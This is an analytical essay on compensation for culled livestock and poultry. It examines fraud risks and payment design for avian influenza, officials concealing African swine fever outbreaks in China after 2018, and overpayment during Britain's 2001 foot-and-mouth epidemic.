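Fraud is the most obvious argument against paying more people. The Cambodian official Kao Phal told The Cambodia Daily that farmers had abused the 2004 cash payments. He said they couldn't sell healthy chickens during the outbreak, so they put them with sick ones to collect compensation. This is one official's account of a policy his government had dropped, but it is plausible given how far Cambodian broiler prices fell during an outbreak.

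The officials who count the birds may also help a dishonest owner. Once a team has destroyed a flock, an auditor can't easily tell whether it contained 300 birds or 500. Paying for birds that are already dead creates another opportunity for fraud, because an owner can claim for chickens killed by other diseases. Newcastle disease and similar infections can kill up to 30 percent of small flocks in some developing countries, and establishing afterwards what killed a particular bird is expensive.

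To plan for the cost of compensation, the World Bank team suggests multiplying the national flock by the share that might need culling, and then by 75 percent of the average farm-gate price. It recommends a share of 5 percent for countries with many small producers and few poultry exports. A country with 100 million birds worth $2 each would need $7.5 million. If backyard keepers owned a third of the birds, covering them would account for $2.5 million of this.

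Delivering the money could be harder than raising it. Compensating the owners of about 1.67 million birds would mean reaching about 167,000 households if the birds were kept in backyard flocks of ten, but only 167 farms if they were kept in flocks of 10,000. Raising the money also has a cost. FAO's *Compensation Programs for the Sanitary Emergence of HPAI-H5N1* (2008) cites an estimate that each dollar of tax reduces economic output by about 50 cents in Southeast Asia and by up to a dollar in Africa.

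Paying everyone may also be unnecessary once the disease is endemic, meaning constantly present. The World Bank team suggests concentrating culls, and therefore compensation, in densely populated areas and around cities, where the virus has more chances to spread between birds and people. Remote backyard flocks would then be a lower priority. This targeting makes little sense during a first outbreak, when one unreported flock can be enough to establish the disease.

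### Witnesses, published rates and cash on the spot

Restricting compensation to large farms doesn't prevent fraud. In Egypt, a committee of a local official, a vet, a bank representative and the farmer counted the birds, but a different team killed them. Nobody compared the number of birds paid for with the number that had died or been culled.

Local checks can help verify compensation claims, as they did in the Vietnamese province of Ha Tay. The province had a census of its animals and made the process public, so officials could compare each claim with the census and neighbours could dispute it. In An Giang province, where most of the poultry were ducks, farmers' figures often didn't match the government's, and officials accused farmers of misstating the number and type of birds to get more money. The experience led to a recommendation that the village head, the local vet and a representative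 of the women's union supervise each cull with the farmer.

Such witnesses can also cheat. The World Bank team warns that local elites may take over monitoring committees, and recommends excluding anyone who stands to receive compensation. It also recommends that local governments publish the names of recipients and the amounts paid. This would help a backyard keeper discover that a neighbour had claimed for 50 chickens that did not exist, or that someone else had collected her payment.

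Owners need to know the payment rate before they decide whether to report, but in one West African country, announcing the exact amounts long before a cull reportedly led to fraud. Officials there recommended waiting until two days before the cull. The team thought this was too late to build trust, and proposed publishing the rules and percentages before any outbreak and leaving only the exact amounts until then. This compromise works only if owners can estimate what their birds are worth.

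Paying compensation on the spot counters the trader's main advantage, ready cash. In Indonesia, vets paid owners at the cull and recorded the birds and the money on a single form, which the vets, the village head and each owner signed. In one Southeast Asian country, owners reportedly handed over a significantly larger share of their birds when paid within 24 hours than when paid after six weeks or more. This is evidence about cooperation rather than reporting, but paying one owner promptly may also convince others to report.

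Carrying cash through a village can be dangerous, so the team recommends sending a guard with the payment officer. Vouchers are safer to carry, but a study in Niger suggested that villagers might not understand them or might struggle to cash them because of distance, bureaucracy or corruption.

Few governments had adopted these safeguards by 2006. Only three of the nine national schemes that FAO reviewed issued culling certificates. Seven of 13 projects financed by the World Bank hadn't specified how soon they would pay, and the others planned to take between one week and two months. A country that promises to pay backyard keepers but has no way to pay them promptly could repeat the North African mistake.

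Large producers sometimes have good reason to share the cost of compensation. In Brazil, associations of larger farms funded some compensation for small producers because foot-and-mouth disease in small herds threatened the larger farms' exports. Poultry exporters could do the same for backyard keepers.

These arrangements would be harder to extend to traders. Neighbours know roughly how many hens a household keeps, but a trader's stock changes every day and may come from several districts. Outside the industrial sector, traders and farmers in developing countries rarely use written contracts, so a trader would often have no proof of where the birds came from or what they cost. Without that proof, officials couldn't tell a trader who had unknowingly bought infected birds from one who had bought them to claim compensation.

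## Who pays and who confirms the disease: African swine fever in China

A farmer whose pigs are dying can't prove without help that the cause is African swine fever. Classical swine fever and blue ear disease (PRRS) also kill pigs, so a claim for compensation usually depends on an official diagnosis. The office that orders the test therefore partly controls p, the farmer's chance of being paid in the formula for the reporting decision. If that office also has to fund part of the compensation, it can save money by not testing.

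When African swine fever reached China in August 2018, the same local governments that investigated suspected outbreaks owed a share of the compensation for any they confirmed.

### The cost of confirming an outbreak

In September 2018 the finance and agriculture ministries set compensation at 1,200 yuan (about $175) for each pig culled because of African swine fever. The central government paid 60 percent of this in central regions and 40 percent in eastern ones, according to *Lack of Recompense Could Leave Pig Farmers Struggling After Swine Fever*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global. The two ministries had set these shares, and one of 80 percent for the west, in their *Guidance on Fiscal Support for Animal Disease Control* (2017).

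| Region | Examples | Central government pays | Province, city and county pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Guangdong, Shandong, Jiangsu | 480 yuan | 720 yuan |
| Centre | Henan, Hebei, Hunan | 720 yuan | 480 yuan |
| West | Guangxi, Guizhou | 960 yuan | 240 yuan |

Guizhou's *Notice on Subsidies for Compulsory Culling for African Swine Fever* (2018) split the local part of the compensation between province, city and county in the ratio 4:3:3, so a county owed only 72 yuan a pig.

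But one report could commit a local government to paying for many farms. Officials had to cull every pig on the infected farm and on all farms within three kilometres, according to the Reuters investigation *Before coronavirus, China bungled swine epidemic with secrecy* (Patton, 2020). If a farmer with 100 pigs reported the disease and the neighbours had 2,000 more, confirming it would cost 2.52 million yuan in compensation. Local governments in an eastern province would owe about 1.5 million of that, but they would owe nothing if they never confirmed the disease.

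The central share could also be slow to arrive. Under the 2017 guidance, provinces claimed it once a year, by 15 March, for animals culled in the 12 months to the end of February. If officials culled a herd in April, the county or the farmer might wait almost a year for the central share.

### Reports that went nowhere

In the first months of the epidemic, some reports led to a quick official response. Caixin Global's *How Deadly African Swine Fever Spread Across China* describes a couple in Liaoning province who reported their dying pigs in October 2018. Officials confirmed five outbreaks in their district within three days.

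Sun Dawu, whose company owned a 20,000-pig breeding farm in Hebei province, described a very different experience in Patton's *Piles of pigs*. Pigs began dying in growing numbers in early January 2019. District officials took samples and said the results were negative. When hundreds of pigs were dying every day, the company obtained a test kit, which gave some positive results. Officials then offered the company subsidies for farm buildings and other investments. On 22 February Sun published the details on Weibo, a social network. Two days later the agriculture ministry announced Hebei's first outbreak, about seven weeks after the company says it alerted the authorities.

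More than 15,000 pigs had died by then. The government compensated farmers only for culled pigs, so it paid nothing for these. If officials had culled them in January, compensation would have cost 18 million yuan, including 7.2 million from the province and its local governments. The saving doesn't show that anyone delayed deliberately. Sun suggested that officials might have missed the virus because they sampled live pigs rather than dead ones, and the district said it had found "discrepancies" in the published account. Sun's company also sold thousands of pigs, which may have spread the disease.

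Managers at two other companies told Patton similar stories. In one case officials declined to test, and in the other, in Shandong province, the official results were negative although the company's own test was positive. Farmers had no other way to get a diagnosis, because China didn't allow the commercial sale of test kits and only a state-approved laboratory could confirm the disease.

More than a dozen farmers later told Patton that they had reported outbreaks that never appeared in the national statistics. One of them, a Henan farmer named Zhao, recalled an official saying that the area had no cases so far: "If I report it, we have a case."

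Caixin's reporters found the same thing in several provinces in 2019. Their article *How Secrecy and Loopholes Fueled China’s Swine Fever Crisis* quotes the head of a farm in Zhaoqing, Guangdong, who said he had reported infections every day. Officials told him that reports had to go up one level at a time, starting from the lowest. They also warned farmers that anyone spreading rumours of swine fever could be arrested. In Wuzhou, Guangxi, the authorities said they had received no reports of the disease, while local people were filming dead pigs floating down the river.

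Farmers who expected officials to ignore them dumped their pigs or sold them quickly, in some cases for less than 4 yuan a kilogram. Traders then took the animals to provinces where prices were higher. According to *Why did African swine fever spread so fast in China?* (2019), a Dim Sums blog post summarising Caixin's longer Chinese report, the traders changed licence plates at provincial borders, used counterfeit ear tags and took back roads around inspection posts. Criminal gangs exploited the lack of reliable information by leaving dead pigs on farms, spreading rumours of swine fever and buying the frightened owners' herds at a discount.

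### From Bobai to Guiyang

The case of Bobai, a county in Guangxi and a national hub for pig trading, shows how an ignored report can lead to an outbreak in another province. Farmers told Caixin that large numbers of pigs began dying there in April 2019. Local vets declined to take blood samples. Nobody organised a cull of the surviving pigs, so farmers sold them to traders from as far away as Shandong.

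A Bobai farmer named Huang, who lost almost 500 pigs that spring, told Patton that she had tried to report the disease by phone. The official said her pigs didn't have African swine fever, but advised her to "hurry and sell the pigs while they could be sold." She sold more than 30 that looked healthy, though she believed they were infected. In Costard and colleagues' simulation, sales of infected pigs that looked healthy were the hardest to prevent from spreading the virus.

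Around 16 May another farmer, Tan Bohui, sold a batch of pigs to traders from neighbouring Guizhou. They took the pigs to a slaughterhouse in Guiyang, the provincial capital, where tests found the virus. The ministry announced the Guiyang outbreak on 18 May, and investigators traced the pigs back to Tan. On 23 May Guangxi's disease control centre confirmed the infection on his farm. On 27 May the ministry listed an outbreak in Bobai, for which official statistics recorded one dead pig.

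Officials then culled the remaining pigs in the infected area, but most farmers had none left to claim compensation for. Their pigs had either died before anyone confirmed the disease or been sold to traders.

So the diagnosis came from another province, whose government wouldn't have to compensate Bobai's farmers. Similarly, in Guangdong, a slaughterhouse in Zhuhai had reported infected pigs that officials traced to a farm in Foshan. Two cases are too few to show that outsiders are generally more willing to confirm the disease, but we would expect such cases if local costs discouraged testing.

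### What Zhaoqing owed

An official in Zhaoqing's animal husbandry bureau, whom Caixin calls Li Dan, said the city's official count of culled pigs requiring compensation was nearly 70,000 by mid-May 2019. At 1,200 yuan each, compensation would come to about 84 million yuan. The central government's 40 percent share would be 33.6 million, leaving 50.4 million for Guangdong, Zhaoqing and its counties to pay. Caixin doesn't say how they would divide this amount, but it describes even a tenth of the total as a heavy burden for such a city.

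Li thought the real number of dead pigs might be twice as high. If officials had culled and paid for them all, the local share would have been about 101 million yuan. Li also estimated that Zhaoqing had lost about 60 percent of its 4.4 million pigs, or 2.6 million. Farmers had presumably sold many of them, but compensating owners for them all would have cost the province and its local governments about 1.9 billion yuan. Yet Caixin reports that the city still had no official confirmation of African swine fever, so some officials were evidently counting culled pigs while others denied that the disease was there.

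The central government seems to have budgeted roughly its own share. In April 2019 the ministry said it had allocated 630 million yuan for culling 1.01 million pigs. That is 624 yuan a pig, or 52 percent of the full rate, which is plausible for a mixture of eastern, central and western provinces. Local governments would have had to provide the other 582 million yuan.

Some farmers didn't receive that money. The owner of the only farm in Shandong with an officially acknowledged outbreak told Caixin that he had received 20 percent of what he was due, according to the blog Dim Sums. Officials had culled 4,500 of his pigs, so at the standard rate he was owed 5.4 million yuan and had received about 1.1 million. He said the central government had paid promptly but the local government was delaying. The blog gives the central government's share of compensation in Shandong as 20 percent, but the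 official figure is 40 percent, so some of the central money may also have been delayed.

Large payments did later reach farmers in Henan. The Pig Site's *Pig farmers in Henan compensated 1.76 billion yuan for swine fever losses* (2020) reports that about 467,000 farmers shared 1.76 billion yuan for losses in 2019, an average of about 3,770 yuan each, enough for three pigs at the standard rate. At that rate, the total would cover 1.47 million pigs, more than the 1.19 million that officials said they had culled nationwide since the epidemic began. Henan had reported only one outbreak, in September 2018. Either much of the money was for something other than official culls, or the official figures omitted many culled pigs. But Wang Shuxi, who lost more than 400 pigs in Henan in March 2019, told Patton almost a year later that he had received nothing.

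### One price for every pig

In January 2019 a reporter asked a ministry official what the government was doing to encourage farmers to report. The official replied that farmers would get an average of 1,200 yuan a pig and so needn't worry too much, according to Huanqiu's *Staff Who Fail to Report Swine Fever Promptly Will Be Held Accountable* (2019). Reuters' *China warns pig trade against African swine fever cover-ups* (2019) made the stronger claim that the ministry considered the payment a sufficient incentive.

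The same official warned that farmers who failed to report mass deaths, or knowingly sold pigs from an infected herd, could face prosecution. Farmers whose late reports allowed the disease to spread would also lose their compensation. This condition puts honest farmers at risk when local officials ignore phone calls, because the farmers may have no proof that they reported in time.

At early 2019 prices, the rate itself was reasonable. The ministry said that 1,200 yuan was about 75 percent of the average hog price (Wang, 2019, *Agriculture ministry sets compensation for pigs killed due to virus*). This implies an average price of about 1,600 yuan and puts the payment at the bottom of the World Bank's recommended range.

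A sick pig was worth far less. At 4 yuan a kilogram, a 110-kilogram pig would bring 440 yuan. Ignoring delay and other losses, reporting would have brought a farmer more money on average than selling if the chance of full compensation was above about 37 percent. So farmers who sold at these prices probably didn't expect to receive the compensation. The Shandong farmer had received the equivalent of only 240 yuan a pig.

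A farmer with healthy pigs who heard a rumour of disease nearby might get close to the normal price by selling immediately, but might face a quarantine or a cull by waiting. Even a guaranteed payment of 1,200 yuan might not have stopped these sales.

The payment of 1,200 yuan a pig became much less attractive as the epidemic reduced the supply of pork. The national hog price reached 34.94 yuan a kilogram in mid-October 2019, according to Huachuang Securities' *Hog Prices Jump More Than 17 Percent* (2019), a broker's report. A 110-kilogram pig was then worth about 3,840 yuan, so the payment covered 31 percent of its value, and a trader could pay more than the government by offering a third of the market price. By 21 January 2026 the price had fallen to 13.39 yuan, according to China Galaxy Securities' *Pet Food Exports Under Slight Pressure in 2025, Pig Farming Back in Profit in January* (2026).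 At that price, the same payment would cover 81 percent of the pig's value.

A flat rate is also unfair to people with heavy pigs. The national rules let local governments vary the payment by size and breed, but farmers in Hunan province complained that they all got the same amount. One said that his nine pigs, each weighing over 300 kilograms, were worth 3,000 yuan apiece, while his neighbour's three small ones were worth less than 1,000. That is implausibly heavy for a fattened pig, and the translation may have confused kilograms with jin (half a kilogram), but the complaint makes sense either way. Owners of heavy pigs also have the best alternative to reporting, because their animals are ready for slaughter.

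Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 farmers, including those in Hunan, in November and December 2018 for *What Determines Pig Farmers’ Epidemic Coping Behaviors*. All had lost their pigs in a cull, and 32 had kept fewer than 30. Some doubted that they would be paid. One remembered earlier compensation arriving late and expected the province, city and county to take the money "one by one". Others talked about duty, fear of punishment, or not wanting neighbours to think them selfish.

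Xu and colleagues conclude that information decisively influenced farmers' behaviour and mattered more than money. Their interviews can't support that ranking, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure how strong each influence was. Everyone in the sample had already gone through a cull, so the study also can't show how farmers who report differ from those who don't.

Guo, Lü and Hu (2023), in *Optimal design of culling compensation policy under the African swine fever*, simulated farmers' decisions about reporting the disease. They used data from 273 farms in eight regions to construct four typical farms, differing in size and breeding method. They then varied the compensation rate and how well local authorities implemented the policy, and calculated each farm's best response to a suspected outbreak. The best response depended on the type of farm and the age of the herd. They recommend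 basing compensation on market value and maintaining strong surveillance. Because the model calculates which response would benefit a farm most, it doesn't show how many farms actually hid the disease.

Raising the compensation rate has a drawback when local governments pay a fixed percentage of it. If compensation rose from 1,200 to 1,600 yuan, the local share in an eastern province would rise from 720 to 960 yuan. Farmers would have more reason to report the disease, but the larger local share would also discourage officials from confirming it.

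### Other reasons for officials to hide outbreaks

Officials said that money mattered. Li told Caixin that local governments issued the certificates needed to move pigs whether or not the animals were infected. A county official in Liaoning told Patton that controlling the disease risked bankrupting the county. But compensation does not seem to be the whole explanation. Officials in Guangxi owed 240 yuan a pig and those in Guangdong owed 720, so officials in Guangxi should have been more willing to confirm outbreaks. What happened in Bobai suggests they were not, though poorer counties might struggle to pay even the smaller amount.

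Political pressure may explain why concealment was common in both. At provincial meetings, superiors told local officials that stopping the disease was their "political task" and ordered them to ensure "no new occurrences", according to Dim Sums. One agricultural official said the prefecture, the level above the county, had refused to accept a report confirming the virus and blamed the deaths on classical swine fever and blue ear disease. It then accused township officials of failing to vaccinate against those diseases and made them buy a truckload of unneeded vaccine.

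The central government had banned this behaviour. In *Eight Prohibitions on African Swine Fever Control*, the agriculture ministry (2018) told officials not to conceal outbreaks, ignore reports or issue false test results. It later said it had disciplined more than 600 local staff for failures in managing the disease. But it also threatened to punish officials if weak control measures allowed an outbreak to spread. Officials who confirmed a case could therefore be blamed if the disease spread, while those who hid one risked punishment only if someone found out. The ministry said that officials who had done their duty shouldn't be punished merely because an outbreak occurred, but local officials may not have trusted this assurance.

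Fear of trade restrictions could have influenced both officials and farmers. A confirmed outbreak brought a quarantine, which stopped farmers from selling outside the area and drove down local prices. Hebei, Shandong and Henan together supplied about a fifth of the pigs slaughtered in China in 2017, and each had reported only one outbreak by March 2020. These provinces had a lot of trade to lose, but with so many pigs they could also have faced enormous compensation bills, so either concern could explain why they reported so few outbreaks.

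Poor testing probably accounts for some missed outbreaks. Many local disease prevention officers had only basic training, and farmers in Shandong said some officers earned just 1,800 yuan a year for part-time work. An inexperienced officer might easily sample the wrong pigs. But lack of skill doesn't explain why officials refused to take samples or threatened farmers who talked about the disease.

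### Farmers or officials?

Some farms hid outbreaks themselves. *Two Farms Blamed for Covering Up Swine Fever Outbreaks* (Teng 2019) describes a ministry investigation of two farms with about 73,000 and 69,000 pigs. The larger farm, in Heilongjiang province, had its first cases in late November or early December 2018, and tissue samples from dead piglets then tested positive. The company didn't tell the authorities until 29 December. The other farm, in Jiangsu, waited several days to report its outbreak. Both sold pigs to brokers without quarantining them first.

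Other farmers didn't think the compensation was worth having. One in Liaoning told Caixin that he didn't want the subsidy, because breeding and raising a pig took two to three years and he would lose too much in a cull.

Official figures suggest that concealment got worse after 2018. Xu and colleagues give 99 reported outbreaks for August to December 2018 and 63 for all of 2019, so the monthly rate fell by about three-quarters. Yet ministry data show that by September 2019 the national herd was 41 percent smaller than a year earlier. From a herd of about 440 million, that is a fall of some 180 million pigs, compared with 1.19 million officially culled. Many of the missing pigs went to slaughter early, and many farmers didn't restock, but it is still hard to believe that the disease became so much less common over the same period.

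These figures don't show who was hiding the outbreaks, but journalists' interviews suggest that by 2019 it was often officials. Many farmers said they had reported the disease without result. They had a motive to say this, especially those who had sold infected pigs. But Li's account comes from inside the local government, and the Guiyang investigation confirmed that the virus was in Bobai while officials there were denying it.

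Officials were therefore probably responsible for more of the outbreaks missing from official records in 2019 than farmers were. One county office can suppress reports from every farm in its area, and farmers who expect this have little reason to report. Farmers and traders probably did more to spread the virus directly, because they moved the pigs. There is no good basis for assigning percentages of responsibility, and in cases like Huang's, where an official told the farmer to sell, both were responsible.

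### The rules since 2019

China's first reforms mainly aimed to pay compensation faster. In July 2019, vice minister Yu Kangzhen said the government had begun settling compensation twice a year instead of once (Ning, 2019, *Battling African Swine Fever*). In September, the finance ministry promised payment within three months rather than six (Wang, 2019, *More financial aid for pig farmers, as swine fever lingers*).

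In November the agriculture ministry (2019) began offering members of the public 3,000 to 10,000 yuan for reporting violations that had caused or spread an outbreak, and up to 30,000 for exceptional tips. The violations included failing to report unusual deaths and issuing false health certificates. People could bypass local officials by calling the ministry directly. But the rewards were for exposing someone else's wrongdoing, and a farmer whose own report had been ignored would still need a diagnosis to claim compensation.

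Chongqing, a large municipality in the west, issued its current rules in April 2025. The municipality's *Notice on Three Implementation Plans* (2025) replaces the flat rate with four payments for pigs culled because of African swine fever:

| Weight of pig | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Under 30 kg | 200 yuan |
| 30 to 65 kg | 500 yuan |
| 65 to 90 kg | 800 yuan |
| 90 kg or more, and all breeding pigs | 1,200 yuan |

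This is fairer to owners of heavy pigs, but the payments rise in large steps. At the January 2026 price, an owner would receive about 67 percent of market value for an 89-kilogram pig and almost 100 percent for a 90-kilogram pig. The amounts also still don't change with the market price.

Chongqing's districts and counties pay 20 percent of the compensation and must advance the other 80 percent until higher levels of government reimburse them. They review claims every three or six months and then have a month to pay. A farmer could therefore wait about seven months if the cull came just after a half-yearly review. The rules cover suspected cases as well as pigs that test positive, but the county's application for reimbursement has to include a diagnostic report. The government of Liyang, a city in Jiangsu, requires the official outbreak notice.

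So those who pay compensation and those who confirm the disease are still closely connected. The central government could separate them by paying all compensation, as the 2017 guidance already provides for state farms under central control and for the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms and towns. This would remove the local financial motive, though not the political one. It would also give local officials less reason to check claims carefully. Guizhou's 2018 notice warned of inflated claims and of farmers deliberately spreading the disease to collect compensation.

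Another way would be to let farmers send samples to a laboratory outside the county, and to date their claims from the day the laboratory received the samples. Farmers could then still claim compensation for pigs that died while officials argued about the diagnosis.

In some places, few culling claims seem to be paid. Pingjiang county in Hunan received 6,600 yuan in central funds for compulsory culling, roughly the central share of compensation for nine full-grown pigs with African swine fever, and 1.67 million yuan for disposing of animals that had died on farms (Pingjiang government, 2025). The county may have had very little notifiable disease, but the figures would look the same if farmers were disposing of infected pigs that nobody had tested.

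## Overpayment and conditions on payment: Britain in 2001 and later rules

In 2001 British law entitled farmers to the value their animals had immediately before catching foot-and-mouth disease. Yet at least 57 farms were already infected when laboratory tests confirmed the disease on 20 February, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. No farmer had reported a suspected case before 19 February, when an official vet checking pigs awaiting slaughter at an Essex abattoir gave the first warning.

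The 57 farmers did not necessarily hide the disease. It had spread mainly through sheep, which often show few signs, and most sheep owners probably didn't know their animals were infected. Investigators did find one farm where the signs should have been easier to see.

### The pig farm in Northumberland

Burnside Farm, at Heddon-on-the-Wall, fattened pigs on waste food. When specialists examined the pigs on 24 February, most were infected and some had blisters that looked 12 days old. Defra's *Origin of the UK Foot and Mouth Disease epidemic in 2001* (2002), a report by the government's chief vet, concludes from this that the disease was present on the farm by 12 February and may have arrived in late January. Alexandersen, Kitching and colleagues (2003) also traced the infection to early February and thought the farm was the most likely origin of the epidemic.

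The farm sent pigs away on 8 and 15 February, and some of them carried the virus to the Essex abattoir. The wind probably carried the virus from the pig farm to sheep on another farm five kilometres away. Sixteen of those sheep went to Hexham market on 13 February, and two days later a dealer took ten sheep from the same group to a larger market at Longtown in Cumbria. At least 24,500 sheep passed through Longtown over the following days.

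In Essex, the agriculture ministry banned local animal movements two days after the vet raised the alarm. At that pace, a report from Burnside Farm on 12 February would have led to a ban on the 14th, after the sheep had left for Hexham but before any reached Longtown. Officials would still have had to find the sheep within a day.

The farmer, Bobby Waugh, denied knowing that his pigs had the disease. The prosecution argued that after 40 years of farming he "must have known" they were ill, The Independent reported. In May 2002 a court convicted him of nine offences (Farmers Weekly, *Guilty verdict*, 2002), including failing to report the disease and feeding pigs unprocessed waste. The judge told him he was not on trial for being the source of the epidemic (Herbert, *Pig farmer is tagged for failure to report foot-and-mouth*, 2002).

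If Waugh did know, compensation might not have persuaded him to report. Market value was no more than an abattoir would pay for his pigs if it noticed nothing wrong, and reporting would also have shut down his business. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely kills adult pigs, so he had time to sell them in the normal way. The animals also weren't worth much. At the rates the government set a month later, the 35 sows he sent to Essex on 15 February would have brought £2,800 as cull sows. Above all, an official visit would have exposed his illegal feeding. Even double the market value may not persuade a farmer who expects a report to end in prosecution.

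There is also evidence that Waugh might not have recognised the disease. Defra says that awareness of it was low and that farmers had received little publicity about its signs since the last outbreak, in 1981. Some of the ministry's vets in the north were also unfamiliar with the signs, according to The Independent's *Farmer found guilty of failing to report foot-and-mouth*. An inspection in December 2000 found two lame pigs on the farm. According to The Independent, Waugh testified that a ministry official visited again on 24 January and then renewed his licence to feed waste food.

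In the 1981 outbreak, by contrast, the ministry knew that the virus might blow across from France and warned farmers to watch for it. A cattle farmer on the Isle of Wight reported the disease promptly, and it never spread beyond his farm. The National Audit Office credits the warnings. The comparison with 2001 isn't exact, because cattle show clearer signs than sheep, but it suggests that a leaflet about blisters might have encouraged early reporting in 2001 more than a higher payment would have.

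The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002) notes that the disease went unreported at Burnside Farm despite the legal duty to report it. It also went unreported despite the legal right to compensation. One farm can show that a promise of market value isn't always enough to get disease reported, but it is weak evidence of how often farmers respond to such a promise.

### How the payments grew

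Once the epidemic began, the government instead paid too much for culled animals. The law didn't define "value", and the ministry took it to mean market value. But the ministry had closed the markets, so valuers had no current prices to go by. They also expected animals to be scarce and expensive when trading resumed, and some probably based their figures on what it would cost to restock.

The average valuation for cattle rose from about £500 in the first four weeks to about £1,500 in May. For sheep it rose from £100 to £300 in July. Some of the increase could reflect a change in which animals officials were culling, since pedigree dairy cattle are worth far more than store cattle.

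By March, ministers thought that valuation was delaying slaughter. On 22 March they let farmers skip it and accept a standard rate instead. The rates were £1,100 for a breeding cow, £150 for a ram, £130 for a breeding sow, £90 for a breeding ewe and £32 for a ewe past breeding (Hansard (2001)). To make the offer attractive, the ministry set the rates within the top quarter of market prices before the outbreak. It expected at least 70 percent of farmers to accept, but only 4 percent did.

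The standard rates mainly served as a minimum, because farmers could take them for their poorer animals and call a valuer for the better ones. Suppose a farmer has 100 breeding cows, half worth £800 and half worth £1,300, for a total of £105,000. Paying the standard rate of £1,100 for each of the first 50 and a valuer's figure for the rest would cost £120,000, about 14 percent too much, even if the valuer was scrupulous. A valuer might also hesitate to value a good cow at only slightly more than the standard rate paid for a poor one.

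The National Audit Office says the rates contributed to the rise in valuations, and the rural affairs minister, Elliot Morley, agreed that they had created minimum prices. But the rates can't have caused the whole rise. Cattle valuations already averaged £905 when the rates came in. By the summer, the average valuation for a sheep was higher than the standard rate for a ram, so valuers must have been valuing animals well above the minimum. Valuations had also risen in the epidemic of 1967–68, and the official report on that epidemic had recommended appointing senior valuers to keep them consistent. The ministry didn't appoint any advisers to monitor valuations until July 2001.

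The valuers' fee may also have contributed to overpayment. It was 1 percent of the valuation, with a minimum of £500 a day and a maximum of £1,500. Raising a valuation from £100,000 to £120,000 would earn the valuer an extra £200 and the farmer an extra £20,000. Below £50,000 or above £150,000 a day, a higher valuation earned the valuer nothing extra. The fee was badly designed, but it probably mattered less than the ministry's decision to let farmers choose their own valuer from a local list, because a valuer known to be strict could lose the whole job. The Central Association of Agricultural Valuers called shopping around for a generous valuer a "corrosive practice".

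Letting farmers choose was meant to encourage cooperation and prevent disputes, but it didn't always work. In the Brecon Beacons, farmers delayed a cull by arguing over the value of sheep bred to stay on their own part of the hill. One reportedly asked for more than £1,000 a ewe (Driver and Davies, 2001, *F&M row grows as valuation scrapped*). He didn't get that much, but a farmers' union said he and the others won substantial valuations. Farmers who can negotiate their payment have a reason to delay a cull, and the virus may spread in the meantime.

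The government abolished the standard rates on 30 July. Morley said it had set them generously to encourage farmers to come forward and to speed up the cull (The Independent's *Clampdown on farm payouts to halt abuse*). The National Farmers' Union objected that farmers hit later would be at a disadvantage when they bought new animals.

Payments to farmers totalled nearly £1.4 billion, including £1,158 million for culled animals and destroyed materials and £211 million for animals slaughtered on welfare grounds. The European Commission reviewed a sample of expensive claims and other indicators and concluded that farmers had received two to three times market value on average, according to the National Audit Office's *Foot and Mouth Disease: Applying the Lessons* (2005). If so, about £580 million to £770 million of the £1,158 million was overpayment. The ministry accepted that the system had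 been flawed but thought the Commission had exaggerated the problem. Britain claimed £960 million from the European Union for the epidemic and received £350 million.

### Did the extra money bring earlier reports?

The generous payments probably made little difference to reporting, because they came after 23 February, when the government banned livestock movements nationwide and closed the markets. Before 20 February, farmers with sick animals could sell them to unsuspecting buyers. After the ban they had few buyers left, and reporting would have looked attractive even at an ordinary rate of compensation.

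A better test may be to compare vets' estimates of the age of the blisters on infected farms before and after 22 March, when the standard rates began. The age of the blisters roughly indicates how long the disease had been on a farm before anyone reported it. A fall in this delay would be only weak evidence for the payment, because farmers were also becoming more alert in those weeks. The records also have problems, since the ministry's database gave no date for the owner's report on 95 of more than 1,800 infected premises, and on another 56 it dated the slaughter before the report.

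### High valuations, fraud and deliberate infection

Overpayment doesn't show that farmers were dishonest, because the strongest evidence is for inflated valuations, which can come from an honest guess about future prices. The valuers' own association told the ministry that values in a minority of cases were "well above what was proper". By April 2002 the ministry had asked more than 150 valuers to justify their figures but hadn't reduced any of those figures.

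By May 2002 the ministry's investigators had received 33 substantive allegations of fraud or abuse. More than half were about bills for cleaning farms, and only eight were about compensation for slaughtered animals or other destroyed items. Of those eight, investigators had closed three without action and were still investigating four, including one of collusion between a farmer and valuers. The eighth led to a prosecution over £3,652 worth of straw. Eight is a small number among more than 6,800 compensated farmers, but for many payments the ministry had no documents to prove that the slaughter had taken place.

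There is less evidence that compensation made farmers careless. From the second week, the disease spread mostly over distances under three kilometres, and the ministry partly blamed farmers who neglected biosecurity. But it didn't show that those farmers were counting on compensation. They may have been exhausted, badly informed or unwilling to disinfect a tractor several times a day. The ministry later enforced much stricter precautions in the worst-affected areas and thought these helped to end the epidemic.

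The most serious allegation was that some farmers infected their own animals. Investigators looked at four such cases, none of which was proved. Three rested on hearsay. In the fourth, a farmer had allegedly infected animals he had recently bought, but government lawyers thought the evidence too weak to prosecute.

Some farmers may still have had a financial motive to infect their herds. In the earlier worked example, a farmer would gain by infecting a healthy herd only if compensation exceeded about 131 percent of its value. If the Commission was roughly right, many payments in 2001 exceeded that. The lack of proven cases could mean that few farmers would deliberately infect their animals, or that doing so is very hard to prove. Either way, repeating the rumours as fact would be unfair to farmers who lost their herds.

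### Healthy animals that nobody could sell

About 130,000 farms were under movement restrictions and got no compensation, because European rules prohibited it. Their owners had to keep feeding animals they couldn't sell. The ministry estimated that the restrictions cost farmers £175 million. If that all fell on these farms, it would average about £1,350 each, but a pig farmer with new litters every week and nowhere to put them could lose far more.

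Meanwhile, farmers whose animals were culled received an average of about £125,000. A farmer under restrictions could therefore be worse off than a neighbour whose animals had the disease. This gave owners of sick animals in restricted areas a good reason to report, but gave owners of healthy animals less reason to keep the virus out.

The government tried to relieve the pressure with a voluntary scheme that paid farmers to have animals slaughtered if the animals were suffering because of the restrictions. It initially paid up to 90 percent of the standard rates, including £900 for a breeding cow, and collected the animals free of charge. In the first two weeks, farmers applied to slaughter over a million animals, although many applications turned out to be duplicates.

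Officials had expected farmers to use the scheme as a last resort. By early April, those at a meeting in the Cabinet Office's crisis centre were told that the rates were giving farmers an incentive to let their livestock become welfare problems. Claims for animals in little distress delayed help for those in serious trouble. Some animals waited up to six weeks, and owners got nothing for any that died before collection.

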